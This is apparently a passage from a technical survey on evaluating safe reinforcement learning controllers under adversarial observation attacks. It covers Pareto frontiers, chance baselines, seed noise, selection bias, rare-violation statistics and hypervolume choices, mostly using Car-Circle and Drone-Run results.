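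*SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on training with hard constraints, objects to any positive limit. It argues that when a violation means a wrecked robot or a road accident, it must never happen, and that a positive limit sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. No method on Car-Circle meets a limit of zero on attacked cost. That is a legitimate result, because it shows that none of these methods is good enough for a task with such a requirement.

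The objection matters less for these seven methods because none has an attacked cost between 9 and 89, so every limit in that range keeps the same two. A paper can list the ranges of limits that keep the same methods, so that readers can check whether their own limit is near a boundary.

### Two more attacks, and one that is missing

Liu and colleagues also tested the same Car-Circle policies under random noise and under the ordinary maximum action difference attack. Taking the worst results over all five attacks changes the table:

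| Method | Lowest return, three attacks | Lowest return, five attacks | Highest cost, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla | 248.05 | 181.03 | 89.23 |
| PPOL-random | 289.17 | 289.17 | 103.52 |
| SA-PPOL | 295.38 | 295.38 | 126.30 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 311.04 | 192.73 | 91.07 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 317.01 | 261.53 | 99.30 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 248.43 | 248.43 | 8.99 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 219.29 | 219.29 | 2.21 |

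All seven methods are now non-dominated. SA-PPOL, which SA-PPOL(MC) previously dominated on every axis, now has the highest attacked return, while SA-PPOL(MC) has fallen by 118 to second from last. ADV-PPOL(MR) is still the only method that meets the cost limit of 5.

None of the five attacks directly minimizes return. The paper includes an attack that does, but reports it for only four tasks, which don't include Car-Circle. On two of the four, both with a four-legged robot, this attack moves PPOL-vanilla from ahead of ADV-PPOL(MC) and ADV-PPOL(MR) to behind them. On the circle task, PPOL-vanilla's lowest return over the three main attacks is 185, against 108 for ADV-PPOL(MC) and 110 for ADV-PPOL(MR). Under the attack on return, PPOL-vanilla falls to 68 and the other two only to 86 and 87. On the speed task, PPOL-vanilla is well ahead of both under the main attacks but behind both under the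 attack on return. It stays ahead on the speed task with the car and the drone.

The least supported conclusion from Car-Circle is therefore that PPOL-vanilla has a better worst-case return than ADV-PPOL(MR). In the five-attack table, ADV-PPOL(MR) already has the better worst-case return, and an attack designed to lower return might widen the gap.

### A worst point that no attack produced

PPOL-vanilla's point on the three-attack plot combines an attacked return of 248 with an attacked cost of 89, but no single attack produced both values. The table lists the return and then the cost under each attack.

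| Method | Adaptive action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla | 407, 21.9 | 248, 38.6 | 296, 89.2 |
| PPOL-random | 443, 41.9 | 289, 70.9 | 313, 95.2 |
| SA-PPOL | 431, 7.5 | 295, 126.3 | 469, 94.2 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 353, 0.1 | 311, 91.1 | 451, 87.6 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 411, 0.3 | 317, 99.3 | 421, 83.9 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 273, 0.0 | 264, 1.4 | 248, 9.0 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 282, 0.0 | 219, 2.2 | 281, 1.7 |

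For both PPOL-vanilla and PPOL-random, the maximum cost attack produced the lowest return and the maximum reward attack produced the highest cost, so each method's plotted point combines results from two attacks. For each of the other five methods, one attack produced both worst values, so the point shows the result of a single attack. The plot therefore makes PPOL-vanilla and PPOL-random look worse, relative to the other five, than they were under any one attack.

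Taking the worst case separately on each axis is standard in multi-objective optimization. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) credits the idea to Kuroiwa and Lee. *Pareto-optimal treatment of uncertainties in model-based process design and operation* (2025) applies it to chemical plants, finding each worst case from a finite list of scenarios, much as the worst cases in the first table here come from a list of attacks.

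The separate worst cases for return and cost are the right numbers to check if the operator requires that return never fall below 240 and that cost never exceed 90, because each requirement has to hold under every attack. If the operator cares about the combined damage from one attack, the separate worst cases can rank controllers wrongly. Suppose each unit of cost cancels 3 units of return. PPOL-vanilla's worst score is then 296 − 3 × 89.2, or about 28, under the maximum reward attack. The worst score for SA-PPOL(MR) is 19, so PPOL-vanilla is slightly better. Combining PPOL-vanilla's separate worst return and worst cost would give 248 − 3 × 89.2, or about −20, and reverse the order.

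*Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013) compares whole sets of outcomes instead. Policy X beats policy Y if, for every possible outcome of X, Y has a possible outcome that is at least as bad on every axis. The 2017 paper notes that this gives the same answer as comparing the worst case on each axis separately when the uncertainties in the different objectives are independent. Here they are not, because a single false observation affects both the car's return and its cost.

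When nominal return is added as an axis, this test puts PPOL-random back on the frontier and leaves only SA-PPOL off it. The maximum cost attack left SA-PPOL(MC) with a return of 311 and a cost of 91. No attack left PPOL-random with both a return that low and a cost that high. One gave it a return of 313 and a cost of 95, and another gave it a return of 289 and a cost of 71. The change makes little practical difference, because at any fixed exchange rate between return and cost, SA-PPOL(MC)'s worst score is still better than PPOL-random's.

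A third option is to give each of the three attacks its own pair of axes, so that one method dominates another only if it does at least as well under every attack. With nominal return, that makes seven axes, and all seven methods are non-dominated. Separate plots for each attack are easier to learn from. ADV-PPOL(MC) dominates ADV-PPOL(MR) on the plot for the maximum cost attack, and the order is reversed on the plot for the maximum reward attack. Each method does better under the attack it trained with, which can't be seen when the worst case on each axis is taken separately.

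Worst cases computed from returns averaged over training runs also tend to be too high. Suppose a method is trained twice, producing two policies. One attack cuts the first policy's return to 200 and leaves the second's at 400, while another attack does the opposite. The table would show an average of 300 under each attack, even though each policy has a worst case of 200. Finding each policy's worst case before averaging would give the correct figure of 200, but readers can't do this from the published averages.

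### Agents that barely move

On Drone-Run, the speed task with a flying robot, five methods are non-dominated over the three main attacks:

| Method | Nominal return | Lowest return | Highest attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla | 346.10 | 339.62 | 79.00 |
| PPOL-random | 342.66 | 265.42 | 33.31 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 263.24 | 263.24 | 13.48 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 226.18 | 225.34 | 6.62 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

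(ADV-PPOL(MC) earned slightly more under every attack than without one, so its nominal return counts as its lowest.)

The SA-PPOL(MR) drone hardly moves. It never speeds or crosses a boundary, so its cost is zero and no method with a positive cost can dominate it. Its policy is also the only one that meets the task's cost limit of 5, so a procedure that picks the highest return among feasible policies would select it.

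Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict within the training method. The maximum reward attack produces false observations that lead the policy to high-reward actions, but the SA-PPOL penalty pushes the policy to act as it does on the true observations, which earns less reward, so training suppresses the high-reward actions that the policy should be learning.

To keep such agents from being ranked safest, Liu and colleagues mark a method as failed if its nominal return is below 30% of PPOL-vanilla's, and leave it out when they highlight the safest methods. On Drone-Run this threshold is about 104, which excludes the idle drone. None of the remaining methods meets the cost limit of 5 under attack. This result is more useful because it shows that none of the seven methods solved the task.

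The 30% floor is arbitrary, but any floor from 17% to 43% would exclude the same results. Across the paper's six tasks, it excludes four results, the highest of which has 16% of PPOL-vanilla's return, and the lowest result it keeps has 44%. A floor of 45% would also exclude ADV-PPOL(MC) on Drone-Circle, and a floor of 65% would exclude both ADV-PPOL methods on Car-Circle, where the remaining methods all have attacked costs of 89 or more.

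The choice of baseline also matters. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, excludes its unconstrained method when scaling rewards. Dividing by the return of a method that ignores the cost limit would push every constrained method's score towards zero on tasks where staying within the limit greatly reduces return. A floor based on such a method would wrongly fail good policies on those tasks. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their floor on PPOL-vanilla, which stays within the limit when undisturbed. Their floor still makes no allowance for return that a method gives up to withstand attacks.

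Their floor also applies only to nominal return, so it doesn't exclude policies that stop working under attack. On Drone-Circle, PPOL-vanilla's return falls from 707 to 122 under the maximum reward attack. Applying that task's floor of 212 to attacked return would exclude PPOL-vanilla, PPOL-random and SA-PPOL. An absolute floor, such as the lowest return at which the drone does something useful, would be better than either version.

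A policy that does almost nothing can also have the highest return instead of the lowest violation cost. In one power-planning task in *SafeOR-Gym*, the return is minus the money spent on generators and transmission lines. The cheapest plan that obeys all the constraints has a return of −268. The DDPGLag algorithm has a return of −19 because it builds almost nothing, and its violation cost is 689,140. The benchmark lists it as Pareto-efficient, which is correct by definition, but its policy is useless for planning a power grid. A return floor cannot remove this policy, but any sensible limit on violation cost does.

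### How many points chance puts on the frontier

If five of seven methods are on a frontier, one way to judge their achievement is to compare that count with the number expected if every score were random and the axes were unrelated.

With two axes, sort the n policies from best to worst on the first. The policy in position k is non-dominated exactly when it is the best of the first k on the second axis. With random scores, the probability of that is 1/k. The expected number of non-dominated policies is therefore

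H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 2.6 for seven policies.

With three axes, sort on the first axis again. The policy in position k is non-dominated if none of the policies above it beats it on both remaining axes. Among the first k policies, an average of H(k) are non-dominated on those two axes, and each of the k is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability is H(k)/k. Adding these up gives

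H(1)/1 + H(2)/2 + … + H(n)/n

For n = 7 the terms are 1, 0.75, 0.61, 0.52, 0.46, 0.41 and 0.37, which add up to 4.1. In *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors*, Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998) credit the general formula to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966) and give a recurrence that extends it to any number of axes.

| Policies | Two axes | Three axes | Four axes |
|---|---|---|---|
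| 7 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 |

The number of methods on the Car-Circle frontier, five, is thus close to the 4.1 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 1.3, from an exact variance formula that Bai and colleagues also give. With three axes and seven methods, a method with random scores has a 59% chance of being non-dominated, so a place on the frontier alone is weak evidence that a method is good. On the seven axes of the attack-by-attack comparison, an average of 6.7 of the seven methods would be non-dominated by chance.

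The share of policies on the frontier falls as the number of policies grows. If policies were scored at random on three axes, about a third would be on the frontier in a sweep of 25, and about a seventh in a sweep of 100. Being non-dominated is therefore stronger evidence when the sweep includes more policies.

The axes in real comparisons are rarely independent. If two axes rank the policies in exactly opposite orders, every policy is non-dominated. If two of the three axes rank them identically, the expected number of non-dominated policies falls to the value for two axes. The chance figure is therefore a reference point, and a count close to it doesn't show that the scores are random. For example, the seven Car-Circle methods clearly differ in attacked cost, even though the size of their frontier is close to the chance figure.

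### Counting frontier appearances in SafeOR-Gym

SafeOR-Gym tests eight algorithms on eight main environments and summarizes the results by counting in how many environments each algorithm is Pareto-efficient on reward and violation. It states the lenient definition of Pareto efficiency, but its published lists match ordinary dominance. For example, four algorithms have no violations in the power-planning task, but only the one with the highest reward is listed, along with DDPGLag.

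The total is 22 appearances. The number expected by chance is H(8) = 2.72 per environment, or 21.7 over eight environments, with a standard deviation of about 3. The total is therefore no evidence that the algorithms differ in quality.

The distribution of appearances is more informative. TRPOLag, which combines a self-adjusting penalty weight with a limit on how far each update may change the policy, appears in seven of the eight environments. If appearances were random, a given algorithm would appear in each environment with probability 0.34, and in seven or more about 0.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the eight algorithms would do this well is about 2%. This is decent evidence for TRPOLag, but somewhat weaker than the 2% suggests, because two of the environments are versions of one maintenance problem and two others are closely related production-scheduling problems.

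The other counts are consistent with chance. SACLag appears four times, and an algorithm would appear at least that often by chance 27% of the time. SACPID appears three times. DDPGLag appears once, and an algorithm would appear at most once by chance 18% of the time. SafeOR-Gym also concludes that trust-region methods, which limit the size of each policy update, are prominent on the frontier. The evidence supports this for TRPOLag but not for the whole family, because CPO, another trust-region method, appears only once.

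Counting appearances also treats all parts of the frontier as equally good. All three of SACPID's appearances have violation costs above 8,000, as do three of SACLag's four. In these cases, as with DDPGLag in the power-planning task, the algorithms are on the frontier because they collect reward while ignoring the constraints. If violation cost is limited to 25, no algorithm is feasible in three of the eight environments. In the other five, the feasible algorithm with the highest reward is TRPOLag three times, and SACLag and OnCRPO once each. This smaller count is more informative because it includes only policies that somebody could use.

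Even these winners may be far from the true frontier. In the inventory-management environment, all eight algorithms have no violations, and the best, OnCRPO, has a reward of 7,599. An optimization solver reaches 11,266, and a textbook rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level reaches 10,949, about 44% more than the best learned policy.

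## Noise, selection and summary scores

Every value in the Car-Circle comparison is an average over a limited number of trials, so repeating the experiment would give a somewhat different frontier. The size of the difference depends on what varies between trials.

### Episodes, seeds and attack runs

Returns vary between episodes of the same policy and between policies trained with different seeds. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists causes including the network's random initial weights, exploration, the order of the training data and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic. Learned attacks add a third source of variation, since a second attacker trained against the same policy may find a more harmful disturbance.

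For n seeds with m test episodes each, the average return has variance

σ_seed²/n + σ_ep²/(nm)

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between policies and σ_ep the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. If σ_seed is 20 and σ_ep is 30, five seeds with 50 episodes each give a standard error of 9.1. Running ten times as many episodes lowers it only to 9.0, while doubling the number of seeds lowers it to 6.5.

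A comparison of training methods is a claim about the policies they would produce if run again, so the right unit is the seed. Five seeds with 50 episodes each count as five observations, not 250. For an operator evaluating one trained policy they have already picked, the right unit is the episode.

Each seed should contribute one worst-case return to the statistics, measured by rerunning the most harmful attack found against that seed's policy. Averaging over attack runs would make the worst-case return look too high, because the average would include weaker attacks.

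Papers often report a standard deviation where readers need a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that a standard deviation describes how much runs vary, while a confidence interval describes how uncertain their mean is. It computes the 95% interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across n runs. This interval is too narrow when there are few seeds, because s is also an estimate. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, it would contain the true mean only about 88% of the time. Student's t distribution corrects this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78.

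The bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't assume normal scores. It draws n scores with replacement from the n observed ones, takes their mean, repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the means as the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it as the default but notes that it generally needs more data. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, finds that bootstrapped 95% intervals are unreliable below about 100 seeds per algorithm and task. With five or ten seeds, the t interval is probably the better choice, but neither interval is trustworthy if some runs fail completely.

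*CRAX* measured how quickly uncertainty falls as seeds are added in safe reinforcement learning, using 20 seeds for each of eight algorithms on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds because a run occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

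### How secure a place on the frontier is

On Car-Circle, SA-PPOL(MC) has a much higher attacked return than PPOL-vanilla. It fails to dominate PPOL-vanilla only because PPOL-vanilla's nominal return is 7.65 higher and its highest attacked cost is 1.84 lower. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations Liu and colleagues report, about 10 for nominal return and 17 for cost.

Those standard deviations cover all 250 test episodes of a method and don't separate variation between seeds from variation within them. The standard error of the 7.65 gap is 0.9 if all the variation is within seeds, in which case the gap is certainly real, but 6.3 if all of it is between seeds, in which case the gap could easily be chance. Averages for each seed would show how much of the variation is between seeds.

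Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to choose the number of seeds from the size of the difference one wants to detect. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level takes about 16(s/Δ)² seeds per method, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. If the reported variation is all between seeds, detecting the gap in nominal return takes about 27 seeds per method, and detecting the gap in cost takes about 1,300.

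A rough calculation of how repeats of the experiment might turn out again assumes that all the variation is between seeds. It also takes the published averages as the true values and treats the axes as independent. On these assumptions, PPOL-vanilla would lose its lead over SA-PPOL(MC) in nominal return in 11% of repeats and its lead in cost in 43%. SA-PPOL(MC) would have to overturn both leads to dominate PPOL-vanilla, which would happen in about 5% of repeats.

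Dominance is much less secure. SA-PPOL(MC) would keep its lead over PPOL-random on all three axes in only about 51% of repeats, so PPOL-random would be excluded from the frontier only about half the time. Because a policy needs to beat a rival on only one axis to avoid being dominated by it, noise tends to put slightly inferior policies on the frontier, and this effect grows with the number of axes.

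Testing every pair of methods separately can also produce false positives. Seven methods and three axes give 63 comparisons, so about three would look significant at the 5% level even if all the methods were identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a correction in such cases, for example dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

Sharing seeds between methods can reduce noise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) starts run i of every variant from the same random number generator state and averages the 50 differences between matching runs. This helps only to the extent that chance affects matching runs in similar ways.

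### The best of 25

Choosing the best of many noisy results makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose a sweep produces 25 policies with the same true return, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest of the 25 measurements will be 1.97 standard deviations, or almost 20, above the true return.

In real sweeps, some of the differences are genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language models that propose and test changes to themselves, gives the average overstatement as

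(1 − h²) σ κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, here 1.97. If true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 10, then σ is 14.1 and h² is one half. The winner looks 14 better than it is, though it really is 14 better than the average policy.

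A cost limit has the same effect. If a policy's true cost is one standard error above the limit, it will pass the test 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured cost will be about 1.5 standard errors too low on average. A list of policies reported as feasible therefore includes some that exceed the limit but passed by chance, and readers can't identify them from the published costs.

Selection on a frontier uses all the axes at once. By the chance formula for three axes, 25 copies of a single policy, measured with independent errors, would produce a "frontier" of about eight points. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports this kind of selection in simulations of molecular alignment. At higher noise levels, the search returned plausible fronts that did not reappear when the same solutions were measured again.

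The remedy is to choose on one set of runs and report on another. An evaluator who picks a single trained policy needs new test episodes. One who picks a training setting, such as the best of 25 penalty weights, needs new seeds, because the old ones may have favored that setting by chance. With ten seeds per setting, a researcher could use five to identify the non-dominated settings and plot the averages of those settings over the other five. Some plotted points will then turn out to be dominated, but the plot should keep them, because removing them would be a second round of selection.

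*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) points out that a decision maker who sees only noisy estimates may pick a dominated solution over the one that dominates it, and argues that an algorithm's score should include the resulting loss. This loss is often small. If one policy is truly better than another by 5 on both returns and each estimate has a standard error of 10, an operator choosing by measured worst-case return picks the worse policy 36% of the time, but loses only 5 on each return. The overstated estimate of the chosen policy's worst-case return may do more harm, particularly if the operator treats it as a guarantee.

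### Bands around a frontier

A bootstrapped frontier shows the uncertainty of the whole curve. The researcher resamples each setting's seeds with replacement, averages their scores and marks the non-dominated settings, then repeats this thousands of times. The share of repeats in which a setting is non-dominated measures how secure its place on the frontier is. The spread across repeats of the best return at each limit on safety violation gives an interval around the curve.

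Each repeat has to find the frontier again, because keeping the original list of non-dominated policies would ignore the uncertainty about which policies belong on it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which studies when to stop a language model's reasoning, solves its optimization problems again in each of 10,000 repeats, after drawing questions and then 16 recorded attempts for each question. For controllers, the two stages would be drawing seeds and then episodes within each seed.

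The resulting intervals are pointwise, meaning each has a 95% chance of covering the true value at its own cost limit. The chance that all of them do is lower. For 20 independent points it would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but neighbouring points on a frontier usually share policies, which raises the chance. A claim such as "method A is better at every cost limit" needs a simultaneous band, which has a 95% chance of covering the whole curve.

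*Varying-coefficient mixture of experts model for dynamic heterogeneous populations* (2026) describes how to build such a band with the bootstrap. The usual procedure finds each resampled curve's largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations then replaces 1.96 at every point. For 20 independent points it would be about 3.0, making the band about 50% wider.

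Neither band corrects for selection. Every bootstrap repeat selects the best controllers from noisy scores, so the average bootstrapped frontier is at least as good as the measured one, which is already too optimistic. Bands are therefore most useful around results from fresh seeds.

Ek, Zachariah and Stoica (2021), in *Learning Pareto-Efficient Decisions with Confidence*, build frontiers from outcomes in the tail. They use conformal prediction, a family of methods that gives guarantees for new cases without assuming a particular distribution. The simplest such guarantee is that a new training run will do at least as well as the worst of n earlier runs with probability at least n/(n+1). If a frontier plots the worst return from five seeds, the next run therefore has at least an 83% chance of reaching it. With 19 seeds, the chance is at least 95%.

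### Violations that never appeared in testing

ADV-PPOL(MR) had no safety cost in any of its 250 undisturbed test episodes on Car-Circle. If a violation occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of 250 episodes without one is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.2%. At 95% confidence, the violation rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%. For larger samples, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

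A printed cost of 0.0 can still include violations. Under the maximum cost attack on Car-Run, ADV-PPOL(MC) has a cost of 0.0 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is what a single unsafe step in 250 episodes would give.

The 1.2% figure also assumes independent episodes, but these 250 came from only five trained policies. If some training runs produce a policy that never violates and others produce one that often does, the sample size is effectively five. Five clean runs are consistent with up to 45% of runs producing an unsafe policy. Even 50 runs leave considerable doubt, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives a 95% interval of 0 to 7.1% for an outcome that occurs in none of its 50 training runs.

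Rare violations can weaken attacks too. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) study functions, learned from experience, that estimate how close a state is to a violation. They prove, under some assumptions, that the bound on the estimation error grows as the policy becomes safer, because fewer samples contain violations. They therefore train a second policy that seeks violations while staying close to the first. This raised the share of violating samples about tenfold in most of their 14 tasks, and the estimates became more accurate in the four tasks where they compared errors.

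The maximum cost attack also uses a learned cost estimate, so it may be least accurate against the safest policies, which would make those policies look even safer. An evaluator could guard against this by training the cost estimate on episodes that include deliberate violations.

### Average cost, violation probability and the tail

A policy with low expected cost can still have episodes with very high cost, which other measures can detect. Suppose policy X has a cost of 4 in every episode, while policy Y has a cost of 200 in 2% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both average 4, so both satisfy a limit of 5 on expected cost. The probability of exceeding 5 in an episode is zero for X and 2% for Y. The conditional value at risk, here the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, is 4 for X and 80 for Y. It reflects the size of a violation, while violation probability counts a cost of 6 the same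 as a cost of 200.

Measures of rare events are also harder to estimate. Fifty test episodes of Y have a 36% chance of containing no violation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, compare estimators by their relative variance, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value. For N episodes and a violation probability p, the relative variance of a simple count is (1 − p)/(pN). With 250 episodes, the typical error is 44% of the true value when p is 2%, and 141% when p is 0.2%. Conditional value at risk has a similar problem because only the worst few episodes contribute to it.

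Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality says that, for any distribution of the episode cost Z with μ below the limit d,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

If most episodes have some cost, they all help to estimate the right-hand side, and the relative variance stays about the same however small the permitted violation probability is. However, the inequality is very conservative because it must hold for every distribution. Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 2% requires a limit seven standard deviations above the mean.

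Tangri and Calliess trained policies on three tasks to keep the violation probability at or below 2%, with 30 seeds per method. In the table, CPO limits a direct count of violations, while CVaR-CPO limits the conditional value at risk. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Violation probability | Seeds meeting the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
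| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

On IcyLake, where the agent crosses a frozen grid, CVaR-CPO's average violation probability equals the limit, but only 53% of its training runs meet it. Canary is more reliable there and on EcoAnt, a four-legged robot with a battery budget, but its return is much lower. On PointGoal, where a robot drives to targets among hazards, Canary and CVaR-CPO are equally reliable.

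The EcoAnt results also show that assuming normally distributed costs can lead to a large underestimate of the violation probability. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. If costs were normally distributed, the violation probability would be about one in a billion. The measured rate was about 0.2%, which is within the upper bound of 2.6% from Cantelli's inequality.

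Counting violations over many episodes is still better for testing a finished policy, because the ceiling from Cantelli's inequality is loose even when it is estimated precisely. The estimate also fails when costs are rare. If 50 test episodes of policy Y contain no violation, the sample μ and σ are both zero, and so is the estimated ceiling.

Even perfectly measured averages can mislead somebody who will run a policy only once. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, imagines a medical treatment that is equally likely to be fully effective but very uncomfortable, or fully comfortable but useless. It averages 0.5 on both effectiveness and comfort, so it dominates a treatment that always scores 0.45 on both. A patient who needs some of each would still choose the second treatment. Similarly, a car that is fast but unsafe in half of its episodes and safe but idle in the other half can have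 good averages even though it is never fast and safe in the same episode.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Some papers reduce a whole frontier to one number, its hypervolume, which Turchetta and colleagues used to choose new settings. The dominated area or volume is measured from a reference point that the author chooses, normally one worse than the policies on every axis. For a single policy with return J and cost C, and a reference point with return J₀ and cost C₀, the hypervolume is the area of a rectangle:

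(J − J₀)(C₀ − C)

A policy that is worse than the reference point on either axis contributes nothing. For several policies, the hypervolume is the area that their rectangles cover together.

PPOL-vanilla has a nominal return of 446.83 and a highest attacked cost of 89.23, while ADV-PPOL(MR) has 274.69 and 2.21. With the reference return at 0, the hypervolumes depend on the reference cost as follows:

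| Reference cost | PPOL-vanilla | ADV-PPOL(MR) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 766 |
| 100 | 4,812 | 26,862 |
| 228 | about 62,000 | about 62,000 |
| 300 | 94,178 | 81,800 |

The ranking flips at a reference cost of about 228. Reference costs of 100 and 300 therefore give opposite rankings, though both seem reasonable, since 100 is just above the higher of the two costs and 300 is the highest cost possible in a 300-step episode. Raising the reference return from 0 to 200 moves the flip to a reference cost of about 127.

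*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common convention for setting the reference point, which takes the worst value on each axis among the non-dominated solutions and moves it outwards by a tenth of the range. Here that gives a reference return of 257.5 and a reference cost of 97.9, and both methods have a hypervolume of 1,648. They tie because, when two non-dominated policies set the range, each gets a rectangle 1.1 times the range on one axis and 0.1 times the range on the other.

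The reference point also affects which shape of frontier scores higher. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two extreme solutions, (0, 5) and (5, 0), with four solutions between them, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), where lower is better on both axes. With the reference point at (6, 6), the four inner solutions score 19 and the two extremes score 11. With it at (11, 11), the inner solutions score 94 and the extremes score 96. A distant reference point therefore favours methods that include an extreme policy, such as one that drives a car very fast and ignores its safety zone.

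For controllers with a cost limit, the limit is a sensible reference cost because infeasible policies then add nothing to the hypervolume. On Car-Circle, this reference cost is 5, and only ADV-PPOL(MR) scores above zero. The score still increases as cost falls far below the limit, though such reductions may have no practical value. Hypervolume is also affected by the frontier's selection bias, so it should be computed from fresh runs too.

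Alongside hypervolume, Röpke reports the maximum utility loss, which is the most utility a user could lose, across a range of possible preferences, by having only the policies in a given set. Suppose each unit of cost offsets between 0 and 5 units of return, depending on the user, and PPOL-vanilla and ADV-PPOL(MR) are the only alternatives. A user with only PPOL-vanilla could then lose up to 263, and a user with only ADV-PPOL(MR) up to 172. If the range stopped at 3, PPOL-vanilla would have the smaller loss. The score depends on the chosen range, just as hypervolume depends on its reference point, but an exchange rate between return and cost is easier to discuss with an operator than a reference point.

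### Ratios with a cost near zero

Xu and colleagues report that their training method, TCRL, reduces safety cost under time-linked attacks by up to "190.77 times". The figure comes from Car-Run, where a policy trained with random noise had a cost of 34.52 and the TCRL policy had a cost of 0.18. The published figure is the reduction, 34.34, divided by 0.18. The ratio of the two costs is 192.

The ratio of 34.52 to 0.18 is extremely uncertain because TCRL's cost, 0.18, is so small. That cost has a standard deviation of 0.26 over ten seeds with 50 episodes each. If all of that variation is between seeds, the 95% interval for the cost runs from zero to about 0.37. Even if the 34.52 were exact, the true ratio could be anything above about 94, with no upper limit.

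The largest ratio doesn't correspond to the largest improvement either. On Ball-Run, TCRL's cost was 1.56, compared with 241.54 for the policy without robust training. That is 240 fewer unsafe steps per episode, seven times the reduction on Car-Run, but the ratio is only 155. Against the strongest older method on Car-Run, TCRL lowered the cost from 0.36 to 0.18. Xu and colleagues call this halving a 100% reduction because they divide by the lower cost. The difference is about one unsafe step every five or six episodes.

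The "up to" figure is also subject to a selection effect, because 190.77 is the largest of 12 such figures (three comparisons on each of four tasks). Reporting both costs with their intervals avoids these problems. If a single relative number is necessary, its denominator should be well away from zero. For example, Yang and colleagues divide each method's cost by that of PPO, which ignores the safety limit, before averaging over tasks.

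## Deciding whether a method is balanced

Even after fresh seeds and confidence intervals have made a frontier more accurate, it still contains several candidate policies, and reasonable rules for choosing among them disagree. In an example from Grand-Clément with two possible sets of dynamics, the frontier is a straight line from the returns (0.5, 4) to (1, 2). Maximizing the sum of the two returns selects (0.5, 4), while maximizing the lower of the two selects (1, 2). Minimizing the largest shortfall from the best attainable return selects (0.6, 3.6), which is 0.4 short under both sets of dynamics. All three are Pareto optimal, so calling a method "balanced" means little without stating the rule used to choose it.

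### Three definitions of balance

In the one-variable control problem, the frontier runs from the gain k = 0.618, which has the lowest nominal cost N, to k = 1, which has the lowest worst-case ratio W. Three common rules each pick a different gain from that range:

- Equal weights: minimize N + W.
- Farthest point: draw a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and take the point on the curve farthest from it, often called the knee.
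- Equal loss: take the gain at which N and W exceed their own best values by the same percentage.

| Rule | Gain k | N | W | N above its best | W above its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 23.6% | 0% |
| Farthest point | 0.796 | 1.705 | 2.578 | 5.4% | 28.9% |
| Equal loss | 0.894 | 1.820 | 2.250 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Equal weights select the end of the frontier with the highest W and the lowest N, even though they sound like the most even-handed choice. This happens because W falls faster than N rises all the way to k = 1.

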